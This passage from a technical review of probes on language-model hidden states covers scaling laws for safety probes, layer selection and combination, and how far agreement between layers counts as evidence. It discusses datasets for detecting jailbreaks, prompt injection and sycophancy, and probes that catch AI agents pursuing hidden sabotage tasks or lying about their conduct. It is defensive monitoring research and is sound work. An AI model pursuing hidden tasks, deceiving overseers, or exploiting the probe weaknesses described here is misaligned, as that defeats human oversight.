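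Steering worked much better here than on trivia questions. Ravulapalli and Chadha moved the hidden state away from the answer the model had given and towards the one the probe had identified. In the fully trained 1.4B model, this corrected 174 of 271 errors, while moving the state the same distance in a random direction corrected 21. Accuracy over all trials rose from 32.3% to 75.3%. The steering direction in this experiment pointed to a particular answer in the prompt, whereas the one in the trivia experiment pointed only to correctness in general.

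### Minimal pairs

Size also affects how many labelled examples a probe needs. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) tried to predict a probe's accuracy from the size of the model and the number of labels. Most public datasets were unsuitable for this. On all 14 they could check, a classifier using only words and word pairs reached an AUROC of at least 0.70, and probes often scored above 0.90 after training on only 32 examples.

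They therefore built six datasets of minimal pairs, each with about a million or more labelled texts. The two texts in a pair have opposite labels and share as much wording as possible.

- In the truth dataset, both texts state a fact about the same subject, but one gives an answer that is true of somebody else. The two sentences about Bruce Darnell are one such pair.
- In the sycophancy dataset, a user states a true or false claim and the assistant agrees with it in the same words. The probe has to detect agreement with the false claim.
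- In the policy dataset, the same content appears with a rule that it breaks or with a rule that it does not break.
- In the general harm dataset, a harmful request appears beside a harmless twin. A question about printing passable banknotes becomes one about printing stage money.
- The jailbreak dataset puts these requests inside text designed to make a model comply, or rewrites them in a simple code.
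- The prompt-injection dataset hides them in data that an AI agent might read, such as an e-mail or a web page.

The truth dataset contains few shortcuts for a probe. The true and false sentences in each pair follow the same template, and the false answer is always of the right type. The test set also covers different relations from the training set, so a probe tested on statements about marriages has seen none in training. Some clues remain in the text. For example, the name Genichi Kawakami makes Gen'ichi a more likely given name than Angelo. A text-only classifier reached an AUROC of 0.85 on statements about given names.

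Pairs in the harm dataset are less closely matched. The two texts typically differ by seven words, and some words occur more often on one side. Even after Wu and Wei rebalanced the data, pairs with "never" only in the harmful text outnumbered those with it only in the harmless text by 7,377, out of 522,671 pairs in total. These pairs control for style much better than the collections that misled Wang and colleagues' probes, but a probe could still use some words as clues.

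### How error falls with size and labels

Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 models from five families: Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Google's Gemma 4, Mistral's Ministral 3 and OLMo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI. The models have 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and all are base models, which have had no training as assistants. For each model, they varied the number of labels from 32 to a million. The formulas below give the error of a probe that reads every layer at once (see "Choosing one layer or combining several"). The error is E = 1 − AUROC, so 0.5 is chance and 0 is perfect.

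With a million labels, the error in judging true and false statements fell from 0.18 for Qwen2.5 0.5B to 0.056 for Qwen2.5 72B. A power law fits the seven sizes well:

E(N) = 0.15 · N^(−0.22)

N is the number of parameters in billions, so the formula gives an error of 0.15 for a model with 1 billion. Each doubling of model size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or 0.86. Wu and Wei treat E(N) as the lowest error that a probe on a model of that size can reach, however many labels it is trained on.

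With D labels, the predicted error is

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D · √N), with B = 3,400

The first term is the floor. The second is the gap between chance and the floor, multiplied by the fraction of that gap that remains. With no labels, this fraction is 1 and the error is 0.5. The fraction falls to one half at B/√N labels, so larger models need fewer labels to close half the gap.

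For a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the floor is 0.15 × 0.5^(−0.22), or 0.175, and the distance from chance is 0.325. With 1,000 labels, the remaining share is 3,400 / (3,400 + 1,000 × 0.707), or 0.83. The predicted error is 0.175 + 0.325 × 0.83, or 0.44, which gives an AUROC of about 0.56. With 100,000 labels, the remaining share drops to 0.046 and the error to 0.19, so the AUROC rises to about 0.81. The table gives the same calculation for other sizes.

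| Parameters | AUROC with 1,000 labels | AUROC with 100,000 labels | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| 3 billion | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| 72 billion | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

A probe on the largest model is predicted to perform about as well with 1,000 labels as a probe on the smallest model does with 100,000. With 100,000 labels, probes on the small models are already close to their best possible performance, so more labels would help little.

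Too few training labels may also explain some of the weak results on trivia questions. Roy and colleagues trained each probe on 400 questions. Wu and Wei also fitted curves for a probe that reads one token at one layer, which is closer to the trivia probes. This probe needed about 1,800 labels to get halfway from chance to its floor on Qwen2.5 0.5B, and about 400 on Qwen2.5 1.5B. Judging a written statement differs from predicting a model's own errors, so these label counts do not apply exactly to the trivia probes. But near-chance scores with 400 labels do not show that a small model's states lack the signal.

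### Why some tasks need more labels

The effect of size depends heavily on the task. The next table shows how many labels Wu and Wei needed to reach an AUROC of 0.80 with Qwen2.5 models. They read these numbers off the measured curves, not the fitted formula.

| Task | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General harm | 600 | 210 | 110 | 96 |
| Prompt injection | 2,700 | 780 | 280 | 250 |
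| Sycophancy | 5,200 | 1,700 | 810 | 870 |
| Policy violation | 200,000 | 23,000 | 2,900 | 2,600 |
| Truth | 310,000 | 11,000 | 3,100 | 6,200 |
| Jailbreak | 430,000 | 12,000 | 3,800 | 5,000 |

Detecting truth requires about 500 times as many labels as detecting general harm with the 0.5B model, but only 28 times as many with the 3B model. The large gap at 0.5B would be expected if missing knowledge is the obstacle, since recognising a request for counterfeit money doesn't require knowledge of obscure people.

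The sycophancy data provide a further test because their claims come from the truth dataset. Wu and Wei kept a fact only if Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct, the assistant version of their smallest model, accepted the true statement and rejected the false one. Only about 12% of the truth pairs passed. The 0.5B model needed 5,200 labels to reach 0.80 with these facts, compared with 310,000 with the unfiltered ones.

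However, the filter does not guarantee that the model knows the facts, because a model that answered yes or no at random would pass a quarter of the pairs. The filter also selects facts on which the small model's verdict matches the label, so a probe could do well by reading that verdict, whether or not it is right for other facts. The sycophancy texts are conversations in ten different formats, which may also affect the number of labels. The comparison supports missing knowledge as an explanation but does not separate it from these other factors.

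The 0.5B model needed 430,000 labels for the jailbreak texts, compared with 600 for the general harm dataset. Missing facts cannot explain this difference, because the jailbreak requests come from the general harm dataset, with some rewrites. In one jailbreak text out of five, the request is in code, for instance with digits in place of letters or the word order reversed. Other requests are hidden in long role-play instructions. A small model probably fails to work out what many of these texts ask for, so its states contain little for a probe to find.

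Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with AI agents. In *Telling FIBS*, they trained probes to detect when a model says something it believes to be false, then used the probes to find actions that served a hidden task. Every probe did far worse on the smallest model of each family. The researchers note that their probes can only be as accurate as the model's own beliefs.

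### Limits of the fitted formulas

Across all 70 combinations of Qwen2.5 model and number of labels on the truth dataset, the formula's typical error is 0.030 and its largest is 0.115. The smallest model, 0.5B, is one of the harder ones to fit. The formula uses the same value of B for all sizes, which puts this model's halfway point at about 4,800 labels, but a separate fit to the model's curve puts it at 8,200. Using 8,200 lowers the predicted AUROC from 0.56 to 0.54 for 1,000 labels and from 0.81 to 0.80 for 100,000.

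These small differences matter when an operator wants to know how many labels to collect. The curve is almost flat near the floor, so a small error in the predicted AUROC becomes a large error in the predicted number of labels. The formula predicts that the 0.5B model will reach an AUROC of 0.80 with about 57,000 labels, but the model needed 310,000.

The constants also differ between families. Doubling the size multiplies the error on the truth dataset by 0.76 in Qwen3.5 but by 0.93 in Ministral 3, and B ranges from about 400 in Qwen3.5 to 3,400 in Qwen2.5. With 1,000 labels, the formula gives an AUROC of 0.57 for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters and 0.74 for a Qwen3.5 model of the same size. An operator therefore cannot use the Qwen2.5 constants for another family. Estimating new constants requires models of several sizes, because fits to just two neighbouring Qwen2.5 models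 gave exponents from −0.08 to 0.57 instead of 0.22.

A probe's error depends on the model's training as well as its size. Wu and Wei probed OLMo 3 7B at several points in its training, using one layer and a million labels. The error on true and false statements fell from 0.286 after 10,000 training steps to 0.111 in the released base model. Training as an assistant lowered it further. With 100,000 labels, the error for the assistant versions of the seven Qwen2.5 sizes was 0.60 to 0.87 times that of the base versions, so the formula for base models probably overestimates the error for the models that developers deploy.

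No model in the study has fewer than 0.5 billion parameters. Applying the formulas to GPT-2 small and the Pythia models below that size means extrapolating to older models that were trained differently. The abrupt change between Pythia 410M and 1B on the name-and-task prompts is a reason to doubt that a smooth curve continues at smaller sizes.

Direct evidence supports using the laws to predict the error of larger models. Wu and Wei fitted the laws to the smaller models of a family and predicted the error of the next size up. With the largest number of labels, 72% of the predictions were within 0.02 of the measured error. Because neighbouring sizes often perform alike, Wu and Wei also tested a baseline that repeats the error of the largest model in the fit. The law was within 25% of the measured error in 72% of cases, compared with 49% for the baseline.

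The laws can also help an operator choose between collecting more labels and moving to a larger model. Wu and Wei compared these options by multiplying parameters by labels, which is proportional to the compute needed to run the training texts through the model. To reach an AUROC of 0.80 on the truth dataset, Qwen2.5 0.5B needs 0.5 × 310,000, or 155,000 units, and the 3B model needs 3 × 3,100, or 9,300. Training a probe on the larger model therefore takes much less compute, and the labels cost less too. In use, though, the larger model needs about six times as much compute per text. For general harm, the 0.5B model needs 300 units and the 3B model 330, so the larger model saves no training compute.

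## Choosing one layer or combining several

The formulas for error and labels describe a probe that uses every layer, but most of the other probes so far use only one. A single-layer probe's performance depends on the choice of layer, but a probe on all layers has many more weights to learn. When researchers averaged the scores of several good layers and changed nothing else, AUROC rose by less than 0.01. Some studies report much larger gains, but in those studies the probe usually also used more tokens or had more parameters, or the single layer it replaced performed poorly.

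### Choosing a layer on held-out data

A researcher who tests a probe at every layer and reports the highest score overstates how well the probe will do on new texts. Any finite set of test texts happens to suit some layers better than others, so the highest score probably reflects chance as well as the quality of the layer.

Suppose probes on 12 layers all have a true accuracy of 0.80, and a researcher tests each on the same 800 texts. Each score will typically be within about 0.014 of 0.80. If the scores varied independently, the highest of the 12 would average about 0.823. If the probes make many of the same mistakes, their scores are correlated and this average is lower. With a correlation of 0.9, it would be about 0.807.

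To avoid this problem, researchers choose the layer on one set of texts and report its score on another. When texts are scarce, they can divide them into several parts, called folds. For each fold, they choose the layer that does best on the other folds and record its score on the one left out.

| | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.753 |
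| Layer B | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.743 |

Reporting the better layer gives 0.753. Held-out selection instead picks the layer that scores higher across two folds and uses its score on the third. Layer A scores higher across folds 2 and 3, so its score of 0.70 is used for fold 1. Layer B scores higher across folds 1 and 3, so its score of 0.71 is used for fold 2. Layer A scores narrowly higher across folds 1 and 2, so its score of 0.76 is used for fold 3. These three scores average 0.723.

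*Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) compared the best layer's accuracy with the held-out accuracy in 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The probes predicted properties of a word's spelling, such as its last letter, in 11 tasks with 800 examples each. The researchers fitted a probe at each of 12 evenly spaced layers, including the embedding, and kept all examples of a word in the same fold. The best layer's accuracy was 0.001 to 0.019 higher than the held-out accuracy, depending on the task. As expected, the gap did not grow with the number of layers in the model, since every model had 12 candidate layers.

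An overstatement of 0.019 hardly matters when a probe beats its baseline by 0.2, but it matters a great deal when one layer is compared with an average of several, because the whole difference may be 0.002. Choices besides the layer add more candidates. For most models, Wu and Wei chose their single-layer probe from 40 combinations of five depths and eight strengths of the penalty on large weights.

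### The depth of the best layer

Wu and Wei tested a probe at every layer of the seven Qwen2.5 models on their dataset of true and false statements. The probe read one token and had 100,000 training labels. The last column shows how much lower its error (1 − AUROC) was at the best layer than at the final layer.

| Model | Best layer | Depth | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16 of 24 | 67% | 0.084 |
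| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 18 of 28 | 64% | 0.085 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27 of 36 | 75% | 0.056 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19 of 28 | 68% | 0.049 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 31 of 48 | 65% | 0.022 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 45 of 64 | 70% | 0.025 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64 of 80 | 80% | 0.018 |

The best layer was always between 64% and 80% of the model's depth. Using the last layer instead reduced performance most in the small models. The first layer was close to chance in every model, with an error of 0.40 to 0.48.

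The best layer differs between model families. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, trained probes to separate factual answers from hallucinated ones, which sound plausible but are false or unsupported. The models read answers from three public datasets instead of writing their own. The best layer of Qwen2.5 7B was layer 18 of 28, or 64% of depth, which agrees with Wu and Wei's result. The best layers were 12 to 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and 14 to 16 of 32 in Mistral 7B, all at or before the middle.

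A fixed rule for choosing the layer therefore performs somewhat worse than choosing the best layer each time. Averaged over the three models and three datasets, the best layer reached an AUROC of 0.952. The middle layer reached 0.941, the layer at three quarters of depth 0.934 and the last layer 0.918. The middle layer is a reasonable default when there are too few labels to compare layers. Rules that rank layers by some other statistic can also pick a poor layer, especially when the training data contain a confound (see "Tests for confounds that all layers share").

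The choice of layer can change whether a study finds an effect of model size. Acharya and colleagues asked models for a word's last letter and probed the final token of the question. In the first quarter of the layers, probe accuracy averaged 0.75 and did not depend on model size. In the second half, it was clearly higher in larger models.

### Combining the scores of separate probes

The simplest way to combine layers is to train a probe on each of them and average the resulting probabilities:

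p = (1/K) · Σ p(l)

Here K is the number of layers in the average, and p(l) is the probability from the probe on layer l, which has its own weights w(l) and offset b(l). If a hidden state has d numbers, the ensemble has K × (d + 1) parameters. LayerMix, Lee and colleagues' version, scores every layer by cross-validation within the training data, keeps the best five and averages their probabilities. For Qwen2.5 7B, which has 3,584 numbers per state, LayerMix has 17,925 parameters.

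A second classifier can learn how much weight each layer deserves. The input from each layer is then a single number, the probe's score, which is also called a margin:

z = Σ c(l) · (w(l) · h(l) + b(l)) + b

Combining the layers' margins with a second classifier adds only one weight c(l) per layer and one offset. The layer probes' margins look better on the texts they were trained on than they will on new ones, so the second classifier should be trained on margins from texts that were not used to train the probes.

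### One probe on all layers joined together

A joined probe treats the states of all layers as one long vector:

z = Σ w(l) · h(l) + b

The formula resembles an average of scores, but a single training run sets all the weights. A probe on all 28 layers of Qwen2.5 7B has 28 × 3,584 = 100,352 weights, compared with 3,584 for a probe on one layer. For Qwen2.5 0.5B, the probe has 21,504 weights instead of 896.

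Averaging the scores z(l) is a special case of this formula, in which each layer's weights are those of its own probe divided by K. The joined probe can also subtract one layer from another. Suppose a hidden state is a single number. At layer 8 it is n, which varies between texts and is unrelated to truth. Layer 9 adds 1 if the statement is false and subtracts 1 if it is true, so the state becomes n + 1 or n − 1. If n varies widely, a probe on layer 9 makes many mistakes and a probe on layer 8 is useless. Averaging the two does not help. A joined probe can subtract the state at layer 8 from the state at layer 9, which leaves 1 or −1, so it is always right.

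A joined probe has to learn such subtractions from labelled texts, and with few texts it can easily learn ones that fit those texts only by chance. Lee and colleagues joined three layers, at one quarter, one half and three quarters of depth, and got an AUROC of 0.870, although the middle layer alone reached 0.941. The joined probe could have matched the middle layer by giving the other two layers zero weight, so the drop must come from how the probe was fitted. The researchers used the same penalty on large weights for one layer and for three, which may have been unsuitable for the longer vector.

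Another method averages the states themselves before applying a probe, as Tenney and colleagues did with BERT:

z = w · Σ a(l) · h(l) + b

The weights a(l) add up to 1, and for L layers the method needs only L + d + 1 parameters. But all layers share the direction w. If falsehood corresponds to a high value of some coordinate in one layer and a low value of the same coordinate in another, the two can cancel.

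### Combining layers and tokens

Most of the more elaborate probes combine tokens as well as layers. The all-layer probe in Wu and Wei's study follows the design of *Constitutional Classifiers++*. At each token it divides every layer's state by the root mean square of its coordinates, so that layers with long vectors do not dominate, and then applies the joined formula. This gives a score z(t) for each token t. The probe smooths these scores with a running average:

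m(t) = (2/17) · z(t) + (15/17) · m(t − 1)

The text's score is the highest value of m from the sixteenth token on. A single suspicious phrase can therefore raise the score of a long text, while one isolated high-scoring token has less effect.

*A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* first summarises the tokens within each layer and then combines the layer summaries. In a simple version with weighted averages, the summary of layer l is u(l) = Σ a(l, t) · h(l, t), and the probe's input is Σ c(l) · u(l), where h(l, t) is the hidden state of token t at layer l, and a(l, t) and c(l) are weights.

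Attention lets a probe weight layers differently for each text, so it can draw mostly on layer 10 for one text and on layer 20 for another. CLAP, which Suresh and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies a small transformer across the layers at one token. The axial probe of Hollinsworth and colleagues combines information across both layers and tokens. It compresses each state to 256 numbers and passes the results through four blocks. Each block first adds information from earlier tokens at the same layer, then combines information across the layers at each token.

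Separating the two steps saves computation. 100 tokens and six layers give 600 states, and comparing each with every other would take 360,000 comparisons. The axial probe makes 6 × 100² comparisons between tokens and 100 × 6² between layers, or 63,600 in total.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a probe called EFC (early-fusion covariance). It joins the layers' activations at each token and compresses the result to 64 numbers. It then calculates each number's average across the tokens, along with the covariance of the numbers, which measures how strongly each pair rises and falls together. A linear classifier takes the averages and covariances as input. Unlike the axial probe, EFC ignores the order of the tokens.

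The table compares the sizes of these probes for models with 2,048 numbers per state, such as Qwen3.5 2B and Qwen2.5 3B. LinearEnsemble averages linear probes, and MLPEnsemble averages small neural networks.

| Probe | Layers | Tokens | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1 | 1 | 2,049 |
| LinearEnsemble | 6 | 1 | 12,294 |
| All layers joined, Qwen2.5 3B | 36 | all | 73,728, without the offset |
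| EFC | 6 | final user and assistant turns | 1,606,017 |
| MLPEnsemble | 6 | 1 | 3,148,806 |
| Axial probe | 6 | final user and assistant turns | 6,823,681 |

### Gains side by side

The next table shows how much AUROC changed in the main comparisons and what differed besides the number of layers. Lee and colleagues did not report averages for small models, so those in the table are calculated from their results for each model.

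| Study | Comparison | Change in AUROC | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Five layers averaged against the best layer, three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters | +0.002 | none |
| Lee and colleagues | The same, eight models with up to 3 billion parameters | +0.004 | none |
| Wu and Wei | All layers against one, Qwen2.5 0.5B, a million labels | +0.08 | tokens, training method |
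| Wu and Wei | All layers against one, Qwen2.5 32B and 72B, a million labels | below +0.005 | tokens, training method |
| Wu and Wei | All layers against one, Qwen2.5 72B, 32 labels | −0.28 | tokens, training method |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Axial probe or EFC against LinearEnsemble, Kimi K3 | +0.09 | tokens, parameters (the layers are the same) |

Only the comparisons by Lee and colleagues isolate the effect of adding layers, and their gains are the smallest of the positive ones.

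### Why averaging good layers adds little

Lee and colleagues state that averaging raised AUROC by 0.0004 to 0.0086 across the nine combinations of three base models and three datasets, but their table of per-model results shows no gain above 0.005 in any of these cases. Averaging five layers reached 0.954, while averaging three or ten reached 0.952, the same as the best single layer.

The comparison slightly favours the single layer, because the researchers chose it by its test scores. An operator who must choose a layer in advance might gain a little more from averaging. LayerMix gained 0.013 over always using the middle layer. The extra work is small. For 5,000 examples, scoring all layers took about 30 seconds on one graphics card, and training the five final probes took another 5 seconds.

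The layers that LayerMix selects are usually neighbours. For Qwen2.5 7B on the TruthfulQA dataset, they were layers 17 to 21, each with an AUROC above 0.93 in cross-validation. Neighbouring states overlap heavily, so probes on them probably make many of the same mistakes, which averaging cannot remove. Adding more distant layers did not help either. Five layers picked for diversity and the average of all layers both reached 0.944. Weak layers can lower an average more than their different mistakes improve it.

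More complex combinations did worse than the best single layer. Lee and colleagues reduced each of 15 layers to one number and trained a classifier on the 15 numbers, which scored 0.862. CLAP, which uses attention across layers, scored 0.928. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CLAP because its developers designed it for text that the model itself generates, and because Lee and colleagues trained it on two thirds of the data in each round but trained their own probes on four fifths.

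Lee and colleagues looked for the reason in the geometry of the hidden states. They subtracted the average state for factual answers from the average for hallucinated ones and called the resulting direction the mean shift. Scoring each answer only by its position along this direction gave an AUROC of 0.834. When they removed the direction from the states, detection AUROC fell to 0.499, and they concluded that the mean shift dominates the signal.

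For a linear probe, that drop is almost guaranteed. Removing the mean-shift direction gives the two classes the same average state in the training data, so logistic regression minimizes its training loss by giving every coordinate zero weight. The rise from 0.834 to 0.952 for the full probe is more informative because it shows that a probe gains a lot from other directions, probably because they help it cancel noise, as layer 8 did in the joined-probe example. If one layer already allows most of this cancellation, adding a second layer helps less.

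These results apply to answers that the datasets supply. In a small test with Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the mean shift from supplied answers scored 0.477 on answers that the model wrote itself, which is no better than chance. The benefit of averaging layers might therefore be larger or smaller when a monitor has to detect a model's own errors.

### Why an all-layer probe needs more labels

Wu and Wei compared their all-layer probe with a single-layer probe on true and false statements. With few labels, the single-layer probe was better at every model size. The all-layer probe first outperformed it at 10,000 labels on Qwen2.5 14B, 32B and 72B, and at about 32,000 labels on the four smaller models.

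This may also help explain why Lee and colleagues got a poor result from joining three layers. Their datasets had between 4,135 and 20,000 examples, and in Wu and Wei's study a joined probe on a 7-billion-parameter model was still behind at 10,000 labels. The two studies used different tasks and joined different numbers of layers, so the comparison is only approximate.

With a million labels, the all-layer probe gained most on the smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, where it gained 0.08. But it also read every token, while the single-layer probe read only the last token of the prompt. Wu and Wei tested the effect of tokens separately on three larger models, using a single-layer probe that learned how much weight to give each of the last 64 tokens. With 10,000 labels, its error was lower than that of the last-token probe by 0.046 on Qwen2.5 1.5B, 0.040 on 7B and 0.025 on 32B.

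At that number of labels, the all-layer probe had not yet overtaken the last-token probe on Qwen2.5 1.5B or 7B. A probe using many tokens at one layer therefore seems to have beaten one using many tokens at all layers, although Wu and Wei scored the token experiment on a smaller set of texts. On 32B with a million labels, weighting the tokens at one layer gained 0.008, while the all-layer probe gained less than 0.005. For these models, the all-layer probe's whole advantage could come from the extra tokens.

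The 0.5B model was not part of the token experiment, so the cause of its 0.08 gain is unknown, though tokens are a plausible explanation there too. Extra tokens, like extra layers, give a probe more to learn, and with only 100 labels the last token alone did better than the learned weights on all three models, by 0.028 to 0.065.

Giving the single-layer probe more capacity did not help with this task. When Wu and Wei replaced the linear probe with neural networks of different sizes on 13 models, the average AUROC fell by 0.001 to 0.004. The number of layers does not explain why the all-layer probe improves with model size. Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B both have 28 layers, and two pairs of Qwen3.5 models also have matching layer counts. Across these three pairs and all six datasets, the larger model's error averaged about 0.70 times the smaller one's, the factor the size law predicts.

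An operator can use the size and label laws to choose between the single-layer and all-layer probes. Wu and Wei predicted from the smaller Qwen2.5 models that the all-layer probe would overtake the single-layer probe on the 32B model at 9,300 labels, and the measured crossing was at 9,100. In 200 random combinations of model and number of labels, choosing by the laws gave the better probe, or one within 0.005 of it, 82% of the time. A fixed rule of switching to all layers at 10,000 labels succeeded 68% of the time, and always using all layers succeeded 61% of the time.

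### Four probes on the same six layers

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared LinearEnsemble, MLPEnsemble, EFC and the axial probe on models that pursued a hidden task in SHADE-Arena, a test environment for sabotage by AI agents. All four probes read the same six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth, so comparing them cannot measure the benefit of adding layers.

After each action, the researchers added a question about the agent's conduct, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", and answered it in two separate versions, one with "No." and one with "Yes." The final score is the probe's score for the "No." version minus its score for the "Yes." version. Subtracting removes the effect of anything that raises both scores equally, such as the topic of the conversation. LinearEnsemble and MLPEnsemble average this difference over the six layers. They exclude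 any layer with a training loss of 0.6 or more, since guessing gives 0.69, but all six layers were below 0.6.

On most of the larger models, the four probes were within 0.05 AUROC of one another. The exception was Kimi K3, an open-weight model far above the small size range, where LinearEnsemble reached 0.89, MLPEnsemble 0.94, and both EFC and the axial probe 0.98. The two ensembles read the same token at the same layers, so the difference between them comes from capacity. Capacity is unlikely to explain why EFC scored higher than MLPEnsemble, because EFC has about 5.5 million parameters for Kimi K3 and MLPEnsemble has 11 million. EFC's advantage more likely comes from reading many tokens, or from the way it summarises them.

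The axial probe and EFC also did better in a test where a hint had led a model to give an answer it did not believe. To establish what the model believed, the researchers asked it each multiple-choice question ten times without the hint and kept only the questions it answered the same way every time. A probe then had to tell whether the model's answer after the hint matched that belief.

For small models, the wording of the added question can matter more than the design of the probe. Changing the question moved a probe's AUROC in SHADE-Arena by up to 0.33 on Qwen3.5 2B, but by at most 0.06 on Qwen3.5 9B and larger models.

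### Deception data on which single layers fail

Nordby and colleagues (2026) report much larger gains. They tested 12 models, the smallest with 0.5 billion parameters, and found that combining layers improved performance by 29% and 78% on two deception datasets where single layers fail.

If these are relative gains in AUROC, the single layer must have scored at most 0.78 on one dataset and 0.56 on the other, because AUROC cannot exceed 1. That would have left far more room for improvement than in Lee and colleagues' study, where the best layer scored 0.952 and a perfect detector would have improved on it by only 5%.

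Averaging several equally poor layers would not produce a gain of 78%. Six layers that each score 0.56 would together reach only about 0.64, assuming independent errors and normally distributed scores. Some other layers probably did much better than the one in the comparison, or the combination used differences between layers that no single layer contains. If other layers did better, much of the gain comes from no longer relying on the wrong layer. An ensemble then helps an operator who lacks the labelled deception data needed to find the right one.

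Nordby and colleagues also found that the direction that marks deception rotates gradually with depth. If it turned by 10 degrees at each layer within the same plane, the directions at neighbouring layers would have a cosine of 0.98, but directions nine layers apart would be at right angles. A probe from layer 8 would still work well at layer 9 but would not work at layer 17. Averaging the states of these layers and applying one direction to all of them would also lose part of the signal.

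Probes fitted to rotated copies of the same states make the same mistakes, as in the earlier example of a layer that reverses a coordinate, so averaging their predictions would change nothing. Rotation alone therefore does not explain why an ensemble of separately trained probes would do better than a single probe.

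## When agreement between layers counts as independent evidence

Suppose that probes at layers 6, 8 and 10 of GPT-2 small all flag the same text. It is natural to treat three flags as stronger evidence of harm than one. The argument for doing so has two premises and a conclusion:

- Each probe is better than chance, so it flags harmful texts more often than harmless ones.
- The probes err independently among texts with the same true label.
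- A text that all the probes flag is therefore much more likely to be harmful than a text that one probe flags.

Earlier results support the first premise for many probes, at least on texts like their training data. The second premise is harder to defend. Statisticians call it conditional independence, and for probes A and B it means that

P(A and B both flag | label) = P(A flags | label) · P(B flags | label)

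The condition applies separately to harmful and harmless texts. Across all texts, the verdicts of two good probes must be correlated because both follow the label. Two probes that are each right 90% of the time and err independently agree on 82% of texts (0.9² + 0.1²), so frequent agreement does not show that they share their mistakes.

A trained model's weights are fixed, so the probes always give the same results for the same text. Independence is therefore a property of a population of texts. It means harmless texts flagged by the probe at layer 6 are no more likely than other harmless texts to be flagged by the probe at layer 8.

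### Three probes that flag the same text

Suppose 1% of texts are harmful, and each of three probes catches 90% of the harmful texts and flags 10% of the harmless ones. The table shows the results for 100,000 texts if an operator acts only when all three probes flag a text.

| | Harmful texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One probe | 900 | 9,900 | 8% |
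| Three probes, identical errors | 900 | 9,900 | 8% |
| Three probes, independent errors | 729 | 99 | 88% |

Before any probe runs, the odds that a text is harmful are 1 to 99. A flag is nine times as likely for a harmful text as for a harmless one, so one flag raises the odds to 9 to 99. A second and third flag change nothing if the probes make identical errors, but if their errors are independent, each flag multiplies the odds by nine again, which brings them to 729 to 99.

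### Partly correlated errors

Between these extremes, the errors of two probes have a correlation r. For harmless texts, if both probes have the false-positive rate f,

r = (P(both flag) − f²) / (f · (1 − f))

For example, suppose each of two probes flags 100 of 1,000 harmless texts. Then r is 0 if their flags overlap on 10 texts and 1 if they overlap on all 100. The next table assumes that the correlation is the same for harmful and harmless texts and that, as before, 1% of texts are harmful.

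| Error correlation | Both flag, per 1,000 harmless texts | Both flag, per 1,000 harmful texts | Share of joint flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 810 | 45% |
| 0.2 | 28 | 828 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 855 | 14% |
| 0.8 | 82 | 882 | 10% |
| 1 | 100 | 900 | 8% |

Even a correlation of 0.2 removes more than half of the gain from the second probe. With three or more probes, pairwise correlations do not determine how often all the probes flag the same text, so an operator has to count those cases directly.

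Averages of scores are simpler. Suppose that, among texts with the same label, the scores of n probes all have the variance σ², and every pair has the correlation r. The variance of their average is

σ² · (1 + (n − 1) · r) / n

The average of k independent scores would have the variance σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of layers:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1) · r)

Twelve layers with a correlation of 0.8 between them count as 12 / (1 + 11 × 0.8), or about 1.2 independent layers. With a correlation of 0.2, they count as 3.75. As the number of layers grows, the equivalent number of independent layers approaches 1 divided by the correlation, so at a correlation of 0.8 it never exceeds 1.25.

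The effective number also determines how much averaging improves a detector. If each of 12 probes has an AUROC of 0.80 and the scores are normally distributed, the averaged score has an AUROC of 0.998 when the probes' errors are independent, 0.95 when their correlation is 0.2, and 0.82 when it is 0.8.

Correlations as high as 0.8 are plausible for neighbouring layers. In the earlier example, every update to the residual stream adds an independent error of the same size, so the total errors at layers i and j have a correlation of √(i/j), where i is the earlier layer. The average correlation over all pairs of 12 layers is 0.68, so the 12 layers provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent layers.

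Lee and colleagues' ensemble results suggest an even higher correlation. Averaging five layers raised AUROC from 0.952 to 0.954. If all five layers were equally good and their scores were normally distributed, this gain would imply a correlation of about 0.97. The real correlation may be lower, because the other four layers were probably somewhat weaker than the best one.

### Whether later layers add information

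A more general argument against independence starts from Alain and Bengio's point that no layer can add information about the input. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about something else. Let Y be the true label, and let H(l) be the hidden states of all tokens after layer l. Layer l + 1 computes H(l + 1) from H(l) alone, so

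I(H(l + 1); Y) ≤ I(H(l); Y)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity provides about another. Anyone who has all the states after layer 8 could run layer 9 and work out the verdict of the layer-9 probe. That verdict therefore adds nothing to what the full set of layer-8 states already contains.

The inequality does not apply to a single token position, because attention moves information between tokens. A probe on the last token after layer 9 can therefore use information that was still at other tokens after layer 8. The inequality also does not apply to averages over tokens. If two tokens have the states 1 and −1 in one text and −1 and 1 in another, both texts average 0, but the next layer's output can still differ between them.

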